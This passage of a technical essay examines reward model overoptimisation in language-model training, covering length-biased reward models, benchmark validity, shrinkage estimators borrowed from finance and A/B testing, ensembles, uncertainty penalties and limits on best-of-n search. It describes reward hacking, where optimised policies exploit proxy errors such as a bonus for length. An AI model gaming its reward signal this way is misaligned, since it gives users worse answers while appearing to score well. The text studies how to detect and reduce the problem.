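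### A reward model that favours length

Suppose developers save six checkpoints during training, and responses get longer as training continues. The reward model measures quality correctly but adds half a point for every 100 words beyond the first 100.

| Checkpoint | Average length in words | Gold reward | Bonus for length | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
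| 3 | 300 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 600 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The developers test the checkpoints on 1,600 prompts, so each half of the data has 800. If the difference in proxy reward between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, its average over 800 prompts has a standard error of 0.035. Checkpoint 6 leads checkpoint 5 by 0.2, or 5.7 standard errors. It will therefore rank first in almost every in-sample half and again in the other half, where its logit is 1.79. The PBO is practically zero, even though checkpoint 6 has the lowest gold reward.

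Retraining the reward model hardly changes this. Suppose the bonus for each 100 words varies between retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.05. Checkpoint 6 would rank below the median only if the bonus fell from 0.5 to less than 0.2, which is more than six standard deviations. If accurate gold labels rank the winner instead, checkpoint 6 comes last every time, and the PBO is 100%.

| What supplies the second ranking | Errors that a high PBO can reveal | PBO in this example |
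|---|---|---|
| The same reward model on other prompts | Prompt noise | Near 0 |
| A reward model trained on other comparisons | Label-sampling noise | Near 0 |
| Independent gold labels | Errors shared by all the preference data | Near 100% |

A reward model that scored responses only on their length would also have a PBO of zero in the first two versions. Developers who chose reward models for their low PBO could therefore favour those with the strongest and most consistent biases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another bias, in a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

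### Equal accuracy, different results

Developers more often test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but equally accurate models can give very different results in a search. The proxy in the earlier three-response example ranked 92% of pairs correctly, and a long search with it ended with a response of quality 0.4. A second reward model might always rank the worst response last, but rank the second-best response above the best on one prompt in twelve. It would also rank about 92% of pairs correctly, but a long search with it would find the response of quality 0.9 on eleven prompts in twelve and the one of quality 0.6 on the rest, for an average of 0.875.

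Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, based on comparing the gold rewards achieved by best-of-1,000 sampling. Their setting was favourable to this test because the same policy generated the held-out responses and the candidates, and the same gold model scored both.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the optimised policy. Reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies that perform differently. For a fixed labelling budget, Wen and colleagues recommend collecting more responses per prompt instead of adding prompts. This fits with best-of-n, which compares many responses to the same prompt.

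Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that reinforcement learning depends on how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to a prompt. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score provides little signal for training.

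### Benchmarks and optimised policies

Public benchmarks of reward models mostly measure accuracy. Malik and colleagues built one from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each for best-of-16 sampling on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests.

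This is good evidence that accuracy predicts the benefit of a short search. But best-of-16 corresponds to only 1.8 nats, and a reward model that helps there could still do harm at $n=1000$.

In reinforcement learning, the benchmark was less useful. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The benchmark roughly identified the weakest reward models, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, with test averages of about 60.3, the average that direct preference optimization achieved. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Several reward models with top benchmark scores failed to improve the policy for this reason. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy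 is necessary but not sufficient for good results.

They also reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs, which measures peak performance. This experiment would not show how quickly performance fell after the peak, which could differ greatly between two reward models with equal peaks.

A benchmark can become in-sample data if developers use it to choose their reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) finds that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench had become negatively correlated with results after optimisation. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and its new version agreed less closely for other teams' reward models than for their own models, which they had not tuned for either benchmark. They consider this a possible sign that developers had fitted their models to the original. Leading models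 also scored at least 20 points lower on the new version, but this is weak evidence of overfitting because the new questions are harder and have more answer options.

### Tests designed to predict overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of held-out test best predict overoptimisation. They studied 14 open reward models on high-school mathematics problems, where the correctness of the answer can serve as the gold reward. For each model, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and fitted curves to the gold reward $f$ and the proxy reward $g$ as functions of $x$, the square root of the KL divergence. They define the degree of overoptimisation as

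$$\gamma=\frac{\int |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int f(x)\,dx}.$$

This measures the gap between the curves, which can be large even if gold reward never falls. For example, $\gamma=1$ in the additive model when gold reward and noise have equal variances.

Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model took over 500,000 model evaluations. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 tests that need less computation. The tests differed in where the correct and incorrect solutions came from, how many there were, and how they were scored. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each of four tests explained for two policies. A reward model passes an item only if it scores every correct solution above every incorrect one.

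| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | $R^2$, first policy | $R^2$, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One written by a person and rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One written by a person and rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

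The first test uses the original RewardBench design for mathematics. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart by length or style without checking the mathematics. Taking solutions from several models worked better than taking them from one model or rewriting one solution in several styles.

With 14 reward models and 16 tests that were all worthless and independent, the best test would have an $R^2$ of about 0.3 by luck. That is far below 0.94, so the better tests contain information about $\gamma$.

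Kim and colleagues also compared $\gamma$ with later results. It strongly predicted best-of-64 results, although for one set of problems the correlation was partly circular, because $\gamma$ was calculated from best-of-n on the same problems. Reinforcement learning results are more independent evidence, and $\gamma$ predicted them with an $R^2$ above 0.7. The tests that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best predictors of these results. One test had an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for $\gamma$ but 0.74 for reinforcement learning, while another reached 0.83 for reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, but with only 14 reward models the difference could easily be noise.

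They then tried one of the better designs on coding and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16, again a short search. It ranked the models more accurately than two existing benchmarks did in both areas, but in safety the relation was too noisy for a significant $R^2$.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward models for reasoning, lists correlation with the optimised policy's performance among its criteria for a good benchmark. That correlation depends on the policy and the amount of search, so a benchmark that meets this criterion at 16 samples may fail it at 1,000. An average over ordinary responses can also hide errors among the highest-scoring ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) objects to comparing average proxy and gold rewards on held-out prompts for this reason, and instead compares the full distributions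 of the two rewards every 300 training steps. That comparison can reveal differences among the highest scores, but it requires gold rewards for the responses that the optimised policy produces.

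## Shrinking the winner's score

A common threshold for judging whether a winning score could be due to selection luck is calculated by assuming that no candidate has any skill. Shrinkage uses an estimate of how much the candidates really differ to replace each score with a forecast of the candidate's true value. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of remedy for the optimizer's curse, and Ben-Haim asked where the probability distributions would come from. When there are many candidates, analysts can estimate these distributions from the scores.

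### The forecast for one candidate

Let $x_i$ be the score of candidate $i$, $s_i$ the standard error of that score, and $\theta_i$ the candidate's true value. Suppose that true values in the group follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the errors are also normal. The expected true value, given the score, is then

$$E[\theta_i \mid x_i] = x_i - \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+\tau^2}\,(x_i-\mu).$$

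The fraction is the share of total variance that comes from noise, so if noise makes up 30% of the variance, the forecast lies 30% of the way from the score to the group average. This is the regression formula for the additive model, with a separate standard error for each candidate. Statisticians call the forecast a posterior mean, and call the method empirical Bayes when they estimate $\mu$ and $\tau$ from the data.

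The formula doesn't contain the number of trials. The true values of all candidates with a given score average to the forecast, and choosing a candidate because of its score doesn't change that average. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* for a company that tests many different product changes and launches the ones that score well. They note that the argument fails if the company tests a single change many times and keeps only the successful tests. The true value is then the same each time and only the luck varies, so the analyst has to correct for the selection explicitly.

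### An example with five checkpoints

Suppose people compare each of five checkpoints with the starting policy on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. A win rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 1.58 percentage points, which is a noise variance of about 2.5 squared percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Win rate | Distance from average | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −3 | 51.5% |
| 2 | 52% | −1 | 52.5% |
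| 3 | 53% | 0 | 53.0% |
| 4 | 54% | 1 | 53.5% |
| 5 | 56% | 3 | 54.5% |

The squared distances add up to 20. Dividing by four, one less than the number of checkpoints, gives a variance of 5 for the win rates. Noise accounts for 2.5 of this, which leaves 2.5 for real differences. Each checkpoint's forecast therefore lies halfway between its win rate and the average of 53%, so the winner's forecast is 54.5%, compared with its win rate of 56%.

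Five candidates are too few to estimate the real differences well. If all five checkpoints were equally good, the right forecast for the winner would be the group average, 53%, but their win rates would still have a variance of 5 or more about 9% of the time. When the variance of the scores is smaller than the noise variance, analysts usually set $\tau$ to zero and give every candidate the same forecast.

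*SAGE* (2026) applies the method to a system that improves a language model's prompts by testing many variants. The variants' average effect was 1.02%, the estimated standard deviation of their true effects was 1.88%, and the average standard error was 3.05%. Noise therefore made up 72% of the variance in a typical variant's measured effect. For a variant with a measured improvement of 6%, the forecast would be only about 2.4%.

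### Publication bias in stock predictors

Finance researchers use shrinkage to estimate how much published results overstate the truth. But journals mostly publish successes, so nobody can observe the spread of all the results. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, therefore fit a model to the part of the distribution they can see, using replications of 207 stock predictors from 140 papers.

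They work with t-statistics, which have a noise variance of one. In their simplest model, the true values, measured in standard errors, have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_\theta$, and journals publish only results with a t-statistic above 2. The noise share is then $1/(1+\sigma_\theta^2)$. The calculation doesn't require the number of unpublished attempts, because the shape of the distribution of published t-statistics is enough to estimate $\sigma_\theta$.

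If no predictor worked, only about 6% of the t-statistics above 2 would exceed 3. In the data, 121 of the 183 predictors with t-statistics above 2 exceeded 3, or 66%. With $\sigma_\theta=3$, the model implies 65%. The noise share is then one tenth, so the published t-statistics overstate the true values by about 10%.

More complex models give similar results. Chen and Zimmermann report a range of 8% to 17% from their earlier work. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) re-estimates the correction on resampled data and finds a peak near 12%, with most values below 26%, which is McLean and Pontiff's upper limit on selection luck. That limit has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so on its own it is weak evidence for whether the true figure is 10% or 25%.

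These corrections apply to predictors that passed academic review. The bank products that Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez studied had Sharpe ratios 73% lower after launch than in their backtests, so an investor who shrank the backtested ratios by 10% would still have greatly overestimated live performance.

### The dispute over published factors

A factor is a portfolio that buys stocks with some characteristic and sells stocks without it. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014) argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* that after so much data mining, it makes no sense to accept a new factor just because its t-statistic exceeds 2. They applied multiple-testing corrections to published results, recommended a threshold of about 3, and concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false.

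Chen and Zimmermann simulated Harvey and colleagues' own model and reached a different conclusion. About 8.8% of factors with a t-statistic above 1.96 were false, meaning they had no true return. A threshold of 2.3 reduced this to 5%, and 3.0 reduced it to 1%. Of the factors that passed at 1.96 but failed at 3.0, 81% were real. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a failed test means, because a strict threshold rejects many factors that have a true return. The average published t-statistic needed shrinking by 13%.

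In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen built a shrinkage model for 153 factors in 93 countries, partly in response to Hou, Xue and Zhang, who had tested 452 factors. According to *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)*, 65% of those 452 failed an ordinary significance test, and 82% failed a stricter one that allowed for multiple testing. Jensen and colleagues show how the share of American factors that pass depends on the method.

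| Method | Share of factors that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's ordinary test | 35% |
| Longer sample, more factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leaving out factors that the original studies had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Testing alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Adding a Benjamini–Yekutieli correction | 75.6% |
| Using the shrinkage model instead of that correction | 82.4% |
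| Adjusting the shrinkage model for publication bias | 81.5% |
| Making that adjustment more conservative | 79.8% |

Alpha is the part of a factor's return that its exposure to the overall stock market does not explain. Most of the rise from 35% to 82.4% comes from changes in the data and in what is being tested, before any shrinkage. Using shrinkage instead of the standard correction changes the result by only about seven percentage points.

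Their model uses a prior in which the average alpha is zero. For a single factor, this has the same effect as adding months of zero alpha to the record. With the publication-bias adjustment, Chen and Zimmermann's figures for the model imply adding about 65 such months to a 420-month record, which shrinks the estimate by 13%.

The model also pools evidence from related factors and from other countries. Jensen and colleagues describe a factor with an alpha of 10% at home and zero abroad. If both markets have the same true alpha, the best estimate before shrinkage is 5%, and the final forecast might be 2.5% for each. Pooling makes the estimates more precise, which helps factors pass, but shrinkage lowers the estimates. In the American data these two effects happened to cancel exactly.

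Returns from after each original study's sample also provide some evidence. Jensen and colleagues used them to test a portfolio of the factors that their model accepted and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction rejected. From 1990 to 2020, the portfolio's alpha was 0.93 times the volatility of its market-adjusted returns, with a t-statistic above five. The stricter test had therefore rejected factors that were profitable as a group. But alphas fell somewhat more out of sample than the shrinkage model predicted, which they say could be due to data mining or to other investors copying the factors.

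López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) challenge the optimistic estimates in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*. They prove that nobody can calculate the share of false discoveries from in-sample statistics alone if the reported results come from a search. Each published t-statistic may come from the best of many versions of the same factor, so its error no longer averages zero. Estimating the share would require either a model of the hidden search or independent data, as *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)* explains. López de Prado and Fabozzi's model of the search implies a much higher share of false discoveries.

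For example, if researchers tried 100 independent versions of a worthless factor and reported the best, its t-statistic would average 2.5. Shrinking it by 10% would leave about 2.3 when it should be zero. This kind of selection could affect many of the 62 predictors in Chen and Zimmermann's data with t-statistics between 2 and 3. It is a much less plausible explanation for the 26 predictors with t-statistics above 6, and it cannot explain returns earned after the original samples ended. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) estimates that at least 75% of the claimed findings are true, which is more cautious than the fitted models' figures. The evidence that most published factors are real is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact share.

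### Shrinkage in online experiments

Technology companies face the same problem when they test product changes on some of their users and launch the changes that scored best. They can repeat an experiment on new users, which directly tests the correction.

The usual method, global shrinkage, uses the same $\tau$ for every experiment. If most changes do almost nothing but a few have large effects, this value is too small for the few, and the formula shrinks them too much. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in a longer version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, give each experiment a local factor that multiplies $\tau^2$. When $\mu=0$, their recommended settings replace $\tau^2$ with

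$$v_i = \frac{x_i^2+\tau^2}{4}.$$

A larger observed effect increases $v_i$, which reduces the noise share. The table shows the difference when the noise variance and $\tau^2$ both equal one.

| Observed effect | Global forecast | Hybrid forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Global shrinkage halves every effect, however large. Hybrid shrinkage removes at most 0.89 in this example, and almost nothing from very large effects.

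Mudd and colleagues tested both methods on 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated on new samples. They measured the average distance between each estimate and the repeat's result. Compared with the uncorrected estimates, global shrinkage reduced this distance by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. Neither method could have reduced it to zero, because the repeats also contain noise. In the 2025 version, the uncorrected 90% intervals covered 92% of the repeat results, so selection had apparently done little damage in this collection.

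Global shrinkage did best in simulations where the assumed distribution of true effects was correct. It did worse than no correction when true effects had very heavy tails, while hybrid shrinkage still improved on the uncorrected estimates.

### When a correction changes the decision

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the error in a winner's score from the cost of choosing the wrong winner. Let $w$ be the chosen candidate and $j$ the one that is truly best. Then

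$$(x_w-\theta_w) - (x_w-\theta_j) = \theta_j-\theta_w.$$

The first bracket is the overestimate of the chosen candidate, and the second compares the chosen candidate's score with the true value of the best one. The right-hand side is the regret, the value lost by not choosing the best candidate. The score $x_w$ cancels, so regret depends only on the choice of candidate, and a correction that doesn't change the choice cannot reduce it.

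Some corrections increase regret. A hold-out test, which Berman and colleagues call sample splitting, removes the selection bias from the estimate but leaves less data for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints differ by two percentage points and the standard error of the measured difference is also two points. The expected regret is 0.32 points if all the data is used to choose, and rises to 0.48 points if only half is used.

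They also simulated experiments with two to ten versions of a web page, using effect sizes from the testing platform Optimizely, where 82% of versions had no effect. Choosing by uncorrected scores gave the lowest regret throughout. With few versions, shrinkage estimated the winner's value with the lowest mean squared error. When one version was far better than the rest, no correction was needed, and shrinkage could make the estimate too low.

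A better estimate can still change the decision when the winner has to meet a fixed standard. Suppose developers would replace their current model only with one that has a win rate of at least 55%. The best of the five checkpoints would qualify on its measured rate of 56% but not on its forecast rate of 54.5%.

### Equal and unequal noise in reward models

When every response has the same noise variance, shrinkage moves every proxy reward the same fraction of the way to the average. Their ranking stays the same, so best-of-n picks the same response and gets the same gold reward. Shrinkage would only give the developers a more accurate estimate of that reward.

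Getting even that number right requires estimating the noise. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons reveals the changing part of the error, $e$, but not the recurring part, $b$. In the earlier example where gold reward, $b$ and $e$ had variances of 1, 2 and 1, developers who counted only $e$ as noise would keep three quarters of the winner's gain in proxy reward, although only one quarter is real. They could find the right fraction by collecting gold labels for a sample of responses and regressing gold reward on proxy reward.

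Shrinkage can change which response is chosen if some responses' scores are noisier than others. For example, several reward models might give similar scores to an ordinary answer but very different scores to one in an unusual format. Suppose gold reward has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the developers know how noisy each score is.

| Response | Proxy reward | Noise variance | Share kept | Forecast |
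|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual format | 2.0 | 3.0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary format | 1.2 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.80 |

The ordinary response has the higher forecast despite its lower proxy reward. If the variances are right, choosing it gives a better result on average, although the unusual response would still be better about 39% of the time.

Shrinkage can favour the noisier response. If the two proxy rewards were −2.0 and −1.2, the forecasts would be −0.50 and −0.80, and the noisier one would win. Selecting on a cautious lower estimate of each reward would penalise uncertainty in both cases.

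Developers could also shrink each response's proxy reward towards the average for similar responses, as Jensen and colleagues do with related factors. This may not help if the reward model overrates a whole group. If it gives all long answers an extra point, their average proxy reward is also a point too high, and shrinking towards that average leaves the extra point in place. Developers would need gold labels from each group to remove it.

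### Extreme responses

A long search picks responses that are rare in the data used to set the shrinkage. If developers collect gold labels for 1,000 ordinary responses, only about one will be in the top thousandth by proxy reward, where the best-of-1,000 winner usually falls. The noise share estimated from those labels then describes ordinary responses much better than it describes the winner.

The earlier three-response example shows how large the error can be. Response C is rare and has the highest proxy reward, but its true quality is only 0.4. Suppose developers had perfect gold labels for an unlimited number of ordinary responses and fitted a straight line to predict quality from proxy reward. The line would be accurate for response A, a common response, predicting 0.88 when the true quality is 0.9. But it would predict 0.92 for C, the highest of the three, and a long search would select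 C.

Shrinkage also cannot predict that optimisation will make responses worse than average. With a noise share between zero and one, the forecast for an above-average score always lies between that score and the average. In the three-response example, the average quality is 0.74, so the forecast would stay above 0.74, but a long search ends at a quality of 0.4.

Jensen and colleagues derive a correction that can push an estimate below the average. They assume that researchers have manipulated their results, which raises the typical reported alpha. The right forecast then shrinks the alpha more strongly and subtracts a constant. A similar constant could represent how much a reward model overrates, on average, the responses that a search selects, but developers would have to estimate it from gold labels for such responses. Subtracting it from every candidate's score would still leave their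 order unchanged.

Hybrid shrinkage could make the forecasts worse. It treats a very high score as evidence of a very large true effect, which is reasonable when the errors are normal and some product changes are much better than others. If the reward model's errors have heavier tails than gold reward, the right forecast moves back towards the average as the score rises. In the hybrid example, the method shrinks a score of 10 only to 9.62, so it would leave the reward model's largest errors almost uncorrected.

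## Changing what gets selected: uncertainty penalties, early stopping and new labels

Developers who want better responses from a search, not just a more accurate estimate of their quality, have to rank the candidates differently, search less or improve the reward model. Researchers have tried each approach on language models and measured the results with a gold reward model or an answer key.

### Ensembles of reward models

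An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models at a time and compared three ways of combining their scores. Mean scoring takes the average, $\bar r$. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest of the five. Variance-penalised scoring lowers the average when the models disagree:

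$$\bar r - c\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the score from model $i$, $k$ is the number of models and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Coste and colleagues got their best results with $c=0.5$. In the following invented example, the scores are already on a common scale.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
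| No model overrates it | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| One model overrates it | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Every model overrates it | 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 | 0.2 |

If the search finds only the responses in the top two rows, mean scoring picks the worse one and the other two methods pick the better one. If the search also finds the response in the bottom row, all three methods pick that one, although it is the worst.

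The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and mostly 44-million-parameter proxies. Since human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues repeated the experiments with a quarter of the labels reversed. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. At that point, the ensembles' gold reward was up to 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. Gold reward never fell with worst-case or variance-penalised scoring, but it did with mean scoring when the labels were noisy.

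In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores only reduced the decline. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered gold reward.

All five models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and in the order of the training data. Disagreement within such an ensemble therefore reveals only some of the changing error, $e$, and none of the recurring error, $b$. Using the ensemble is closer to running a trading strategy through several simulation programs on the same prices, as Yin and colleagues did, than to testing it on prices from new years. Giving each model a separate share of the comparisons would have made their errors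 more independent, but each model would have been less accurate.

Shared errors matter more in a longer search. Suppose each of five reward models badly overrates 1% of responses. If their errors were independent, all five would overrate only one response in ten billion. But if a tenth of each model's errors were common to all five, they would all overrate one response in a thousand, and a search over 1,000 samples would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

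Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the members sometimes made the same mistakes. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, cite this result and add that training several reward models often takes too much compute. Coste and colleagues considered the extra compute modest, since the members can share one pretrained model.

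Later researchers have also averaged the parameters of several reward models into one, which runs as fast as any one of them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this method, along with mean and worst-case scoring, on reward models from successive rounds of data collection. Unlike the models in the 2023 experiments, these had learned from different comparisons, but pooling the comparisons to train one reward model still gave the largest improvement.

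### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Pessimism means selecting on a cautious lower estimate of reward. Yu and colleagues call their version caution. It needs only one reward model, and it lowers the scores of responses unlike those the policy usually produces.

1. Have the policy write responses to a set of training prompts. Nobody needs to label them.
2. Run each response through the reward model and record the internal values at an intermediate layer (the tenth, in the main experiments).
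3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those values from the prompt and response.
4. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the reward model's actual internal values. It should be small for familiar kinds of response and large for unusual ones.
5. Put this difference and the proxy reward on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the difference from the reward, and select the response with the highest result.

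Caution reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning method that gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations where a predictor makes large errors. It resembles the deflated Sharpe ratio in finance, which makes a separate allowance for the uncertainty of each strategy. But that ratio measures uncertainty from a strategy's own returns, while caution estimates it from how unusual the response is.

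Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter policy and up to 512 samples per problem. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics and a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples, then at 512.

| Test | Proxy reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
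|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The paper's main reported gain of 15.5% on GSM8K compares caution at its best number of samples with ordinary best-of-n at 512. When both use 512 samples, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms. On the two harder tests, picking the most familiar response and ignoring the proxy reward worked best, so using the reward model made results worse there, even with the penalty.

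The penalty's effect depends on its weight and on the predictor's target and size. On GSM8K, a weight of 0.2 barely helped: accuracy peaked at 79.5% and fell to 72.5% at 512 samples. Weights of 0.6 to 0.8 kept it above 80%. Predicting the internal values of a random network instead of the reward model gave at most 74.9% at 512 samples. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's values more accurately but led to worse choices, probably because they could also reproduce the values for unusual responses.

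In one example, a word problem about laundry, the response with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and caution moved it to 996th place. That response also lacked the required format for the final answer, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

### Why caution helps in a linear model

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model where responses are lists of normally distributed features. A two-feature version shows how the argument works. Let $X$ be a response's gold reward and $Z$ an irrelevant feature, drawn independently from standard normal distributions. The reward model mistakenly adds them, so the proxy reward is $X+Z$. This is the additive model with equal variances, in which best-of-n achieves 71% of the gain from selecting on $X$.

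Suppose the penalty is exactly $|Z|$, the size of the irrelevant feature without its sign. The cautious score is then

$$X+Z-|Z| = \begin{cases} X & \text{if } Z\ge 0,\\ X-2|Z| & \text{if } Z<0.\end{cases}$$

The score used for selection never exceeds the gold reward, and equals it for about half the responses. The selected response must therefore be at least as good as the best response in that half.

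| Samples | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, caution | Gold gain, selecting on $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | at least 2.2 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | at least 3.0 | 3.24 |

The general theorem allows many features and an imperfect penalty. It shows that the response caution selects falls short of the best available one by less than a fixed limit, however many samples the developers draw. The best response has an ordinary amount of the irrelevant features, so its expected penalty does not grow as more samples are drawn, while its gold reward does.

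In this model, best-of-n's gold reward also keeps rising with more samples, so the theorem does not explain how caution prevents a fall. The proof also assumes that the predictor learns only from responses without the irrelevant features, but in the experiments it learned from the policy's ordinary responses, which may well have them. The model assumes that unfamiliar features never improve a response, whereas in practice caution could reject a correct but original solution. Caution would also miss an error that is common in ordinary responses.

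### Penalising a change in the whole distribution

Besides analysing best-of-n, Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic rule that limits how much the distribution of responses changes. It uses the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]-1.$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much less when a very rare response becomes common. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence but about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger for the exploit that Kwa and colleagues constructed for heavy-tailed errors.

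How well any such rule can do depends on coverage, the expectation in this formula when $\pi$ is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy always gives a response that the starting policy writes 1% of the time, coverage is 100, and a search needs roughly 100 samples to find that response. A lower value means good responses are easier to find.

According to Yu and colleagues, the rule is optimal when the reward model's average squared error is small, and its performance does not fall as the number of samples grows. However, it rarely beat best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$. They attribute this to its treating all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to overrate them. (Adam Block worked on both methods.)

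### Limiting the search with gold labels

Developers can also keep the proxy reward and search less aggressively. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{t\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward. At $t=0$ every response is equally likely, and as $t$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Russo and Zou describe a similar method, in which an analyst picks at random from the top few candidates to reduce selection bias.

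Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, show that for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-t}}.$$

This limit is always below $t$, so developers can set a ceiling in nats by choosing $t$, then draw as many samples as they like. With $t=2$ and 1,000 samples, the limit is 1.99 nats, compared with 5.9 for ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues conclude that the smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

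The best value of $t$ or $n$ depends on where gold reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls this point the hacking threshold. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from responses that have both proxy and gold scores. It first replaces each proxy reward with its percentile $u$, a number between 0 and 1. Let $g(u)$ be the average gold reward of responses at that percentile. Best-of-n selects percentile $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so its expected gold reward is

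$$G(n)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

HedgeTune looks for the value of $n$ at which the slope of this curve is zero, which means solving

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

and rounding the answer to a whole number.

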